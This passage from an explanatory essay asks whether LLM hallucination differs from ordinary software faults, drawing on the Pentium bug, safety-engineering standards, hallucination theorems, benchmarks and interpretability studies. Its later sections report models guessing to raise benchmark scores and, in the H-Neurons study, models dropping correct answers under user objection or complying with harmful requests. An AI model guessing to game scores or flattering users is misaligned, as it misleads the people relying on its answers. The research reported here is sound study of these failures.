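Intel's Pentium processor gives an older example of wrong output that looked normal. In 1994, a year after Intel released the chip, the number theorist Professor Nicely noticed errors in calculations with prime numbers. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) recounts how he traced one of them to the division 1/824633702441, which came out wrong on three Pentium computers and right on older machines. The Pentium computers returned a number without crashing or printing a warning, and in most cases of the flaw the mistake was in the ninth or tenth decimal digit.

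The Pentium worked out a quotient in steps, somewhat like long division. At each step it had a remainder p and a divisor d, and it consulted a table to choose a digit q from −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. It then computed the next remainder:

next p = 4(p − qd)

Edelman explains in *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug* (1997) that the method works only while the remainder stays between −8d/3 and 8d/3. If the remainder p is just under 8d/3, the correct digit is 2, and the next remainder is just under 4(8d/3 − 2d), which equals 8d/3, so it stays within the limit. On the flawed chips, five of the table's 2,048 entries held 0 instead of 2. With q = 0, the next remainder is 4p, or roughly 10d, which is so far outside the limit that no later choice of digits can correct it.

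Only about one in every 9 billion random divisions reached one of the bad entries, so random testing was unlikely to find them. Systematic testing could also miss them. Edelman quotes Pratt, another analyst of the flaw, who pointed out that engineers won't try to write a test for a table entry they believe is unreachable. Intel estimated that a typical user would encounter the problem once in 27,000 years. IBM, which had a competing processor, suggested that customers could encounter it every few days. Intel eventually agreed to replace everyone's flawed chips, at a cost of $475 million.

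The Pentium flaw undermines much of the informal case for treating hallucination as something new. The circuit ran exactly as Intel had built it and gave a plausible wrong answer without warning every time someone entered one of the affected pairs of numbers. In the taxonomy's terms, this was an unsignalled content failure, like the wrong birthdays.

The Pentium division bug differs from a hallucination in what engineers could do about it. They could trace the wrong answers to five missing entries in a table, and everyone agrees on which five. How the entries came to be missing is still disputed. Intel blamed a script that omitted those five, while *Intel's $475 million error*, which examines the chip under a microscope, points to a mathematical mistake that omitted sixteen, eleven of them harmless. Intel fixed the bug by filling all the unused entries in the table with 2, so the chip could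 no longer reach one that was wrongly empty.

Division also has a mathematical specification. The Pentium followed IEEE 754, a standard for computer arithmetic under which the result of a basic operation should be accurate to the last binary digit of the number's main part, so anyone could check whether its answer to a given division was right. Edelman describes the algorithm in enough detail that a reader can look for failing divisions without using a Pentium, and reports that another researcher, Bryant, had a method for checking the table. No comparable description of correct weights exists for checking DeepSeek-V3.

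The two failures also differ greatly in frequency. In the 2026 test, even the best model invented about one in every 28 package names it mentioned, while Intel's flaw affected one division in 9 billion. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but the gap helps explain why Intel could treat its flaw as an exception and why developers of language models have to manage hallucination as a regular part of the product.

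### Harm without malfunction

With the Pentium, an engineer could say that the table was wrong. But safety engineers have long dealt with accidents in which every part did what its specification required. Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* uses the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as an example. As the spacecraft descended, its landing legs unfolded and produced spurious signals, as expected. The software's engineers had learned to interpret such signals as a landing, so the software shut down the descent engines and the lander crashed. Investigators attributed the loss to this sequence, in which both the legs and the software had met their requirements.

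Leveson calls this a component interaction accident and uses it to separate safety from reliability. A reliable system satisfies its specified requirements over time and under given conditions, while a safe one avoids unacceptable losses. A chemical plant that makes its product on schedule while leaking toxins is reliable but unsafe. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that people can likewise compromise safety by doing their jobs reliably, if those jobs serve other goals.

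Leveson defines "failure" more narrowly than the 2004 taxonomy by Avižienis and colleagues. For Leveson, a component that meets its requirements hasn't failed, even if the requirements were bad. If a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, the brakes haven't failed, because nobody designed them to stop a car in that distance. Under the taxonomy, a system that meets a bad specification has failed, because it doesn't do what people need. A language model that meets its requirements and invents a birthday has therefore failed under the taxonomy's definition but not under Leveson's. Both would count the wrong birthday as a problem to solve, so the disagreement is about the word "failure".

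The Mars lander failure closely resembles that of the agent whose surrounding software fed it old alerts and error logs. It is less like the error about Kalai's birthday, which arose inside one component. That error is closer to the case of the brakes, which someone relied on for more than they could do.

Leveson's approach also counts against assuming that another safeguard makes a system safer. Dulac, Marais and Leveson describe the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, where a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off in 1966 and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Similarly, a second model that checks the first one's answers may well help, but it adds another component that can be wrong.

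The car industry has gone further by creating a separate standard for harm that occurs without a malfunction. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) addresses hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems in a different series, ISO 26262. One volume of that series, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3*, excludes "nominal performance", or how well a system does its job when nothing is broken. This exclusion matters for a car that brakes automatically, because the car may mistake a pedestrian for a shadow even when its camera, processor and software have no faults as ISO 26262 defines them.

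ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards of this sort and calls their cause a "functional insufficiency". According to ISO's summary, the insufficiency may lie in the specification of what the vehicle should do or in how well the system performs. The standard gives several examples that it describes as particularly relevant to machine learning, including a system that can't perceive its surroundings correctly and one that handles variations in what its sensors detect poorly.

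Of all the precedents, this one most supports a separate class for hallucination. A language model that states a false date while its code and chips work correctly has something very like a functional insufficiency. But the standard also states that "one could interpret the functional insufficiencies addressed in this document as systematic faults". ISO separates the two because they need different measures, and does not claim that they differ in nature. Engineers deal with a malfunction by removing or containing a fault. For an insufficiency, they may also restrict what the vehicle attempts, have it hand control back to the driver, or plan for reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road.

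Those measures carry over to chatbots quite easily. A developer can restrict an assistant to certain subjects, pass hard questions to a person, and assume that some users will copy answers without checking them. The standard applies only to road vehicles, so the comparison with chatbots is an analogy.

### What is left of the novelty claim

No programmer can find a line in DeepSeek-V3's weights that reads "03-07". Developers can make such answers rarer with more training or by giving the model documents to consult, but more training may also change the answers to many other questions, so developers then have to check whether any got worse. This differs from the calculator and the Pentium, but it bears more on repair than on classification, because the 2004 definition of a fault doesn't require a line of code.

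No one has a complete specification of truth, though partial ones are easy to write. For example, a model should name only packages that exist, and it should give a birthday only if it knows the date. Specifications for ordinary software can also be incomplete, and Avižienis and colleagues expected specifications to contain faults "as does any system". But the developers of a payroll program can add a missing rule once they discover it, whereas completing a specification of truth would require writing down every fact a user might ask about and keeping the list up to date.

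The most important difference may be the range of subjects a general-purpose model covers. Khlaaf argues that safety engineers can't assess a system's risks until they know the conditions under which it should behave properly. Developers of self-driving cars call these conditions an operational design domain. Defining one lets them write testable requirements, such as a rule against crossing a lane boundary if that would force another road user to brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. General-purpose models have no such domain, and Khlaaf considers their risks intractable to assess because they have too many possible uses. Khlaaf proposes defining a domain for each application and assessing the model there.

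*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (2026) classifies the errors that experts found in a system's answers about their own papers. The experts could see mistakes that an outsider would probably have missed, such as subtle misstatements of a method or of the order of events. The categories also include invented citations and failures to combine several papers properly. They partly overlap with general lists of hallucinations, but the researchers thought this one use merited a separate scheme. Medicine, law and cookery would presumably each need their own additions.

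Engineers who build systems around language models have kept much of the old vocabulary and added to it. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) applies the word "fault" to software that connects models to outside tools, and cites the 2004 taxonomy. In *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, Vinay (2025) lists fifteen failure modes, including reasoning that drifts over several steps, incorrect use of tools and changes in behaviour between versions. Vinay considers these patterns fundamentally different from those of earlier machine-learning models, but still treats reliability as a systems engineering problem.

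None of the remaining differences is unique to language models. An encyclopaedia also covers an open range of subjects, and its publisher has no complete specification of the truth either. But an editor who finds a wrong birthday can correct that line without changing any other entry.

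## How a model can work correctly and still say false things

Mathematicians have proved that base models, which learn only to predict text, can be expected to produce falsehoods even when they run correctly. The proofs also give a rough estimate of how often, but they don't apply directly to assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, because developers can train an assistant to say "I don't know".

### What pre-training rewards

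During pre-training, an algorithm feeds the model real text and checks what probability the model gave to each token that came next. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of that probability, and training reduces the average penalty. In the textbook example, the model gave "all" a probability of 0.44 after "So long and thanks for". If the next word in the text is "all", the penalty is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If it is "that", to which the model gave only 0.08, the penalty is about 2.53.

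This average is the cross-entropy. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the newest version of their theory, write it for whole texts:

L(p̂) = E over x drawn from p of [−log p̂(x)]

Here p is the distribution of real text, x is one text drawn from it, p̂(x) is the probability the model gives to that text, and E means the average.

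The formula doesn't depend on whether x is true. Suppose that after a certain phrase, 70% of documents continue with one word and 30% with another. A model that gives the two words probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average penalty of about 0.61. A more confident model, with 0.9 and 0.1, has an average penalty of about 0.76, even though it favours the same word. The penalty is lowest when the probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If the 30% all repeat the same mistake, the model with the lowest penalty gives that mistake a probability of 0.3.

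Truth still influences a model's output indirectly. People who write accurately about the same event tend to agree, so the most common statement about a well-covered subject is usually true. That is how a model can learn to continue "A: Charles" with "Darwin". False statements in the training text are an obvious source of false output, but the theorems about base models assume that the text contains no errors.

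### A birthday the model has never seen

Suppose a base model has to complete a sentence giving someone's birthday, and the training text never mentioned it. Ignoring leap years and the slight seasonal pattern in births, the model does best by giving each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. Its average penalty is then ln 365, or about 5.90.

The model might instead put half its probability on 3 July and divide the rest equally among the other dates. The penalty would drop to 0.69 for people born on 3 July but rise to 6.59 for everyone else, averaging about 6.57. Training therefore pushes the model towards the even spread.

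A model that gives each date a probability of 1/365 is calibrated, because each date is right for about one such person in 365. All its arithmetic can be correct, and no further training on the same text could improve it. Yet when the software selects a date, the answer is wrong 364 times in 365. Choosing the most probable date wouldn't help, because all the dates are tied.

The model makes these errors only because it has to name a date. A base model can also write "I don't know", but it will tend to do so about as often as the phrase appears in the text it learned from. If writers admitted ignorance in one in ten comparable passages, the model would abstain about one time in ten and give a date the other nine, almost always a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues therefore argue that clean training text with plenty of abstentions would not cure most hallucinations.

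The three birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai look like draws from a distribution of this kind. But three answers are too few to show that they are, and DeepSeek-V3 is an assistant that its developers had also trained in other ways.

### Facts that appear only once

Real training text covers some birthdays and not others. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) worked out how often a base model should be expected to state falsehoods in that situation. Their example is a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday. No rule would let anyone deduce this, so a model that hasn't seen it in training has no way to check it. But a model can work out that 572 is less than 120,523, because it can learn the rule for comparing numbers and apply it to numbers it has never seen.

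The calculation uses a method Alan Turing devised for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements about people's lunches, and 200 of them appear only once. If someone removed one statement at random, there would be a 20% chance that no other copy remained. By the same reasoning, there is a roughly 20% chance that the next lunch statement anyone writes is not in the training text.

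A calibrated model has to reproduce this pattern, so about a fifth of its own lunch statements must be ones it has never seen. But there are far more plausible false lunches than true ones, and the model has nothing to tell them apart. Nearly all of that fifth will therefore be false. For a training set of n documents, Kalai and Vempala prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ M − C − 300F/H − 7/√n

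M is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by n. C measures how far the model is from being calibrated. F is the number of true facts of the relevant kind, and H is the number of plausible falsehoods. For lunches, H is far larger than F, and modern training sets make n very large, so the last two terms are close to zero.

The proof covers calibrated base models that write without a prompt. It assumes that each document contains at most one such fact and that no unseen fact is much more likely than the others. Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. They also say that their theorem doesn't explain invented references, because most published articles appear several times in the training text, on author pages, in indexes and in other articles.

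*Innovation* (2026), a later paper on the same framework, points out that a "fact" here is any statement that belongs to the range of documents from which the training text comes. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it wrote something absent from Wikipedia, even if it was true. The mathematics therefore matches the everyday idea of truth only for subjects that the source covers accurately and completely.

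### From classifying statements to writing them

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* extends the result to models that receive prompts and can answer "I don't know". A language model gives every text a probability, so it can be turned into a classifier by labelling texts above a chosen cut-off "valid" and those below it "error". Kalai and colleagues prove that if this classifier often gets the labels wrong, the model must often write errors.

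The simplest version has no prompts and uses these quantities:

- V is the set of valid texts and E is the set of plausible texts that contain an error. |V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in each.
- err is the probability that the model writes a text from E.
- err_iiv is the classifier's error rate on a test called "Is-It-Valid". Half the test items come from the training distribution, which is error-free, and half are random picks from E. The classifier labels a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|.
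- δ is the difference between how often the model writes texts above the cut-off and how often such texts occur in the training distribution.

The theorem is then

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The classifier can make two kinds of mistake, and each accounts for errors in the model's writing. The first is accepting a false text. Each false text makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the classifier accepts a text only if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The model therefore writes an accepted false text more than twice as often as that text appears in the test.

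The classifier may also reject valid texts. Suppose the rejected ones make up 30% of real text, and so 15% of the test. If the model's δ is zero, 30% of its output must also be texts below the cut-off. Valid texts can't fill much of that 30%, because there are only |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest must be errors.

The version with prompts has the same form, with V and E counted separately for each question. In the birthday example there are 364 wrong dates and one correct date, so the cut-off is 1/364. The model gives every date a probability of 1/365, just below the cut-off, so the classifier rejects them all. It misclassifies only the true dates, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date is above the cut-off, so δ is zero. The theorem gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%, and the actual rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

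Suppose "I don't know" also counts as valid, and a model always gives that answer. The model makes no errors, and the theorem still holds. In this example, "I don't know" never occurs in the training text, so putting all the probability on it makes δ equal to 1 and the lower bound negative.

δ measures how much the mix of likely and unlikely texts in the model's writing differs from the mix in its training data, which isn't quite calibration in the ordinary sense. An assistant that admitted ignorance exactly when it lacked the information would have a large δ, although its users would probably think its confidence was well judged. Kalai and colleagues likewise write that models trained to be assistants should not hallucinate and should therefore be poorly calibrated.

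There is good reason to expect a small δ in base models. If a model wrote texts above the cut-off too often, scaling down their probabilities would reduce the cross-entropy, so thorough training should already have scaled them down. GPT-4's base model showed a related kind of calibration in OpenAI's multiple-choice tests, whose results Kalai and colleagues reprint. Its confidence closely matched its accuracy, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning.

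### How far the theorem goes

For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues derive a more specific bound. They call a question a singleton if the training data answers it exactly once. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N, the number of training examples. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. With 100 million training examples, a singleton rate of 20% and a δ of zero, the model must be wrong at least 18% of the time. They also prove that an efficient method can train a calibrated model whose error rate is no higher than about 20.1% in this case, so the singleton rate is a good estimate as well as a lower limit. According to Kalai and colleagues, later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirm the relationship.

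Famous people's birthdays and the capitals of countries appear many times in the training text. If every fact of some kind appears repeatedly, the singleton rate is zero and the bound allows an error rate of zero. In practice, models rarely get capitals wrong.

Other hallucinations come from a model that is badly suited to its task. Trigram models, dominant in the 1980s and 1990s, predicted each word from only the two before it. They couldn't tell whether "was completely out of" should lead to "her mind" or "his mind", because the earlier "She" or "He" was too far back. Kalai and colleagues show that if the "She" and "He" sentences are equally common, a trigram model must be wrong at least half the time.

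In a modern example, DeepSeek-V3 was asked to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" and answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. It processes text as tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE", so individual letters are hard for it to identify. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D.

The second premise is less convincing for these errors. No model could work out an unrecorded birthday, but another model counted the Ds correctly, so V3's wrong count looks more like a weakness in its design. An engineer could reasonably call that weakness a fault under the broad 2004 definition, even if every calculation ran as written.

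### Why assistants go on guessing

Post-training removes many of the errors that pre-training leaves behind. Kalai and colleagues argue that the rest survive partly because of how people grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model, like a student taking such an exam, can therefore expect to score higher by guessing than by leaving a question blank. If it is asked for a birthday it doesn't know, a random date earns 1/365 of a point on average.

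A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points, then guessing scores higher on average than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above t, where L = t/(1 − t). The table shows the average score for guessing.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
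| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 | −8.97 |
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| **Guessing pays above** | **0%** | **50%** | **75%** | **90%** |

(The 2025 paper gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3, as the 2026 version does.)

Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale. An unhelpful "I don't know" might score 3 or 4 on it, while a fair answer that contains hallucinations scores 5 or 6.

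The 2026 paper compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and gave no answer to 2.6%. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and gave no answer to 63.2%. o4-mini scores higher on accuracy alone, although it made more than three times as many errors.

Kalai and colleagues then told both models that only right answers would earn credit, so they should guess if unsure. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, but its share of wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. Because only the instructions had changed, most of the difference between the two models' original error rates came from how readily they answered, not from how much they had learned.

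They also tested a simple remedy on four more powerful models. Each model answered every question twice, checked whether its answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. With Gemini 3 Pro, this cut accuracy from 71% to 61%, but with a penalty of 1, it raised the score from 0.43 to 0.52. A company that cared only about accuracy would have rejected the remedy. When the researchers stated penalties of 3 or 9 in the question, all four models scored below zero without the remedy, so each would have done better by never answering.

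These experiments show that common scoring rules favour a model that guesses. They involved no training, so they can't show how much of any assistant's hallucination comes from developers chasing high scores. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that people who use chatbots rarely say how confident an answer should be, which makes the proposed tests somewhat artificial.

So for assistants, the second premise is true but incomplete. GPT-5-mini could run correctly and still get either a fifth or three quarters of the questions wrong. The error rate depends on instructions and training that people choose, and the 2004 taxonomy already has a category for bad deliberate choices by developers.

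### The inevitability theorem

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, make a much broader claim. They treat a language model as any computable function that takes a string of text and always returns another. They also assume a "ground truth" function that gives exactly one correct output for each input. A model hallucinates if, however much training it has had, its output differs from the ground truth on at least one input.

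The proof uses diagonalisation, a technique that Georg Cantor introduced to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. List all the models in one direction and all the possible questions in the other, then define the truth so that the first model is wrong about the first question, the second model about the second, and so on. With three models and yes-or-no questions it might look like this:

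| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **Yes** | No | Yes |
| Model 2 | No | **No** | Yes |
| Model 3 | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |
| "Truth" | No | Yes | No |

Every model now has at least one wrong answer. The same construction works for an infinite list of models if a program can generate the list. If answers can be any string, one can also choose a correct answer to each question that differs from the answers of all the models up to that point in the list. Each model is then wrong about infinitely many questions. A single model is a list with one entry, so Xu and colleagues conclude that every computable model hallucinates in at least one such world.

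The proof's weakness is that it starts with a model and then constructs a truth function which that model gets wrong. Every model therefore fails on some function, but nothing in the proof connects that function to birthdays or Nobel Prizes. A simple lookup table can give the correct birthday for everyone on any finite list.

The theorem also applies to any program that turns text into text, not just language models. Even a pocket calculator that accepts typed sums qualifies, so the theorem can't show that hallucination is a different kind of failure from an ordinary software fault. Its definition of hallucination doesn't require the output to be coherent, so meaningless strings count too.

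Xu and colleagues name some real tasks that are too hard for certain models. One is listing every string of length n from a two-letter alphabet. There are 2^n such strings, more than a quadrillion when n is 50, and a model whose running time grows only as a power of n can't write them all. But a model could fail at this task without saying anything false, by replying that the list is too long.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem but dispute its importance, because a model can fail on infinitely many questions and still fail extremely rarely. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time and so on. A model that failed on every question after the twentieth would fail only about once in every million questions asked.

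They prove that enough good training data and a suitable method can bring the probability of hallucination as close to zero as anyone likes, if developers know something about how long the inputs will be. They conclude that when hallucination causes practical trouble, the trouble comes from the data or the algorithm, not the diagonal argument. But their proof doesn't show that anyone could collect enough data, and clearly no one could for birthdays that were never recorded.

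A simpler reply is that a model doesn't have to answer. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers only what it can look up in a database of questions and answers or work out with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and the sum of 3 and 8, and it never hallucinates. In a plain-language summary of their work, they say hallucinations are not inevitable, because language models can abstain when uncertain.

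Xu and colleagues agree that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They also agree that their theorem for individual models doesn't apply to a model that can consult outside sources, because it doesn't learn about the truth only from training examples. They maintain, correctly, that a model that answers even one question outside its training data will hallucinate in some possible world, but that world need not be the one in which people use the model.

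The database system is also not very useful. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. Search helps with many questions, but it can find nothing, and a test that gives no credit for abstaining still rewards guessing in those cases.

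The results cover different models and rest on different assumptions:

| Result | Models covered | Main assumptions | How a model can escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai and Vempala | Calibrated base models writing without prompts | Error-free training text, arbitrary facts | Further training that reduces calibration |
| Kalai and colleagues, general bound | Any model, but the bound is informative only if δ is small | Error-free training data, and prompts of the same kind as in training | Abstaining, which makes δ large |
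| Kalai and colleagues, singleton bound | The same | Also that the answers are random and unrelated to each other | Abstaining, or seeing every fact more than once |
| Xu and colleagues | Every computable model trained only on examples | A truth function chosen to defeat the model, with one correct output per input | Never answering, or consulting outside sources |
| Suzuki and colleagues (a positive result) | Some model that always gives the same output for the same input | Enough good data and some knowledge of input lengths | Not applicable |

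### Wrong answers and abstentions in late 2026

Some newer tests score wrong answers and abstentions differently. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a set of factual questions from many fields, with scoring that penalises incorrect guesses but not refusals. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis, the testing company behind it, released *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder version without the questions that had become too easy.

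Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't fully correct. A model that answers 90 questions out of 100 correctly and gets the other ten wrong therefore has a hallucination rate of 100%. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

The lowest hallucination rate among the leading results is 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Gemini 4 Carbon has a rate of 11% and the best net score, 54. Claude Fable 5.1 has the best accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. These figures are enough to work out roughly how the last two models' responses divide up:

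| | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | About 59% | About 5% | About 37% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | About 22% | About 10% | About 69% |

Fable answers more questions correctly than Carbon, but it also gives more than four times as many wrong answers. Which is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, Fable scores 68 and Carbon 59. With a penalty of 1, Carbon scores 54 and Fable 46. With a penalty of 3, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable about 2.

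Progress has been quick by this measure. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the best models scored slightly above zero. A little later, Gemini 3 Pro Preview led with a net score of 13, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. It was right 54% of the time, but its hallucination rate was 88%, so it answered about 40% of all the questions incorrectly. Carbon's accuracy is only a little higher, on a harder set of questions, so most of Google's improvement seems to have come from models abstaining instead of guessing.

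A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge. In an earlier set of results from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. Larger models can give more right answers and more wrong ones at the same time. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, reports that Mythos 5.1 does both compared with Mythos 5, because it abstains less often on factual questions it must answer from memory. Its net score is slightly lower.

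The test with questions most like the theory's rare facts draws them from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language when researchers collected them. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results for an earlier model, Mythos Preview, reports that the model gave wrong answers to 12.1% of these questions across 12 languages and answered "unsure" to 55.2%.

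## Whether true and false answers come from the same process

A language model has no separate routine for making things up. For each token, the software turns the text so far into lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers, which apply the same operations in the same order to produce a set of probabilities. Mythos Preview, for example, used the same weights when it answered correctly, when it answered falsely, and when it answered "unsure" to a rare question. In this sense, Karpathy is right that a hallucinating model is doing what it always does.

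Even if true and false answers come from the same process, something may still have gone wrong when an answer is false. A payroll program runs the same code for the employees it pays correctly and for those it doesn't. A model's weights are fixed after training, but its activations, the numbers passing through its layers, change with every prompt. True and false answers could therefore share every operation and still differ in their activations. Some part of the network might also do a recognisable job when the answer is true and fail to do it when the answer is false.

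### How Claude 3.5 Haiku declines a question

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) identifies a candidate for such a part in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model Anthropic released in October 2024. A model's neurons, its computing units, are hard to interpret because each one usually takes part in many unrelated tasks. The researchers therefore built a substitute for part of the model out of 30 million "features", many of which correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas. They traced which features strengthened or weakened which others, then changed the features' activity in the real model to see whether its answers changed as expected.

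Without the chat format, the model continued "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". Lindsey and colleagues call this reasonable, because such a sentence usually ends with a sport and the model had no information about Batkin. In the chat format, the model declined to answer. The mechanism they propose has four steps:

1. Any question in the chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, so declining is the default.
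2. A name activates "unknown name" features, also by default, and these strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. If the name is familiar, it also activates "known entity" and "known answer" features, which weaken both of the other groups.
4. The model answers if the "can't answer" features become weak enough, and otherwise it declines.

The table shows what happened when the researchers changed these features.

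| Question | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which sport does Michael Batkin play? | None | Declined |
| | "Known answer" features strengthened | A seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | None | "Basketball" |
| | "Known answer" features weakened | Sometimes a word such as "Underspecified" |
| | "Unknown name" features strengthened | Did not decline |
| Name a paper by Josh Batson | None | Declined |
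| | "Known answer" features strengthened | A hallucinated answer |
| Name a paper by Andrej Karpathy | None | A paper Karpathy did not write |
| | "Known answer" features strongly weakened | Declined |

The question about Karpathy is the only one here that produced a hallucination without any tampering. Karpathy's name activated several of the same "known" features as Michael Jordan's, though more weakly. The model then named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in Karpathy's field that he did not write. Anthropic's plain-language account of the research, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), calls this kind of event a "misfire", in which the name is familiar enough to switch off the refusal but the model lacks the fact the user wants.

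On this account, the model guessed the false title in the ordinary way, much as it guessed "Pickleball". The failure was in the step before, which should have stopped it from guessing.

The evidence has large gaps. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose to publish cases where it worked. They also had to change the features far beyond their normal levels to get interesting effects. Strengthening the "unknown name" features didn't make the model decline the question about Jordan. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

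In an earlier paper, *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) identified patterns of activity in a model that differ depending on whether it can recall facts about a person or film. They used a tool trained on a base model, but changing the patterns also changed when the chat version refused to answer. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have repurposed an existing mechanism for recognising names. In *Where Confabulation Lives*, Ardoin, Cai and Wunder likewise found patterns linked to inventing facts about unknown entities, and could alter a model's behaviour by changing them.

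### Neurons that predict hallucination

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for individual neurons associated with hallucination. They asked each model trivia questions ten times and kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without declining. This removed answers that were wrong only because of an unlucky random draw. For the tokens that contained the answer, they measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output:

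contribution of neuron j = ‖output due to neuron j‖ / ‖output of the whole layer‖

The bars mean the length of the arrow that a list of numbers represents in space. The researchers then trained a classifier to predict false answers from these contributions, with a penalty that pushed most neurons' weights to zero. The neurons left with positive weights, called "H-Neurons", made up between 1 and 35 of every 100,000 neurons, depending on the model.

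The researchers tested the classifiers on new questions, including some about things that don't exist, such as a medicine called "volor pri octacap". They compared the results with those of classifiers that used the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

| Questions | Accuracy with H-Neurons, six models | Accuracy with random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| General trivia | 70.1–83.6% | 56.1–68.4% |
| Questions people typed into a search engine | 63.3–71.5% | 53.0–59.7% |
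| Biomedicine | 66.0–75.5% | 52.8–66.9% |
| Invented things | 43.1–96.7% | 50.6–80.9% |

Most of these results are well above chance, but a classifier that is right three times in four still makes many errors. For Llama-3.1-8B, the H-Neurons did worse than random neurons on questions about invented things.

Gao and colleagues tested what the neurons do by multiplying the neurons' activity by factors from 0 to 3. Amplifying them generally made models more likely to accept a false premise (such as a question about cats' feathers), follow misleading text, drop a correct answer when a user objected, or help with a harmful request. Dampening them generally had the opposite effect. The pattern was uneven, and smaller models changed more than larger ones. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons reflect a general tendency to comply with the user, and that answering without knowledge is one form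 of this tendency.

These tests measured compliance, not how often the models got ordinary factual questions wrong, so they don't show that H-Neurons switch hallucination on and off. The researchers say that simply dampening the neurons isn't an adequate remedy. The classifiers also worked on the corresponding base models, whose H-Neurons changed relatively little during later training. If the neurons do contribute to hallucination, they seem to have started doing so while the model was learning to predict text.

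Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search on two small models. Their classifiers also predicted hallucinations, but changing the neurons had a tiny effect. In one model, silencing the nine neurons they had selected from 348,160 lowered trivia accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, compared with 48.2% when they silenced random neurons in the same layers.

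The fall is statistically significant, but if these neurons caused hallucinations, one might expect silencing them to make the answers more accurate. A possible explanation is that the scoring treated refusals as wrong, so a model that declined more often would have scored lower. The researchers also didn't check whether silencing the neurons damaged the model's other abilities.

They also found that the choice of neurons was partly arbitrary. The method selected 22 neurons across three sets of questions, and the activity of 19 of them closely tracked that of neurons it had left out. No neuron was selected for all three sets. Unlike the five bad entries in the Pentium's table, these neurons look like a sample from a larger group in which many neurons carry much the same information.

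### Reading errors from a model's activity

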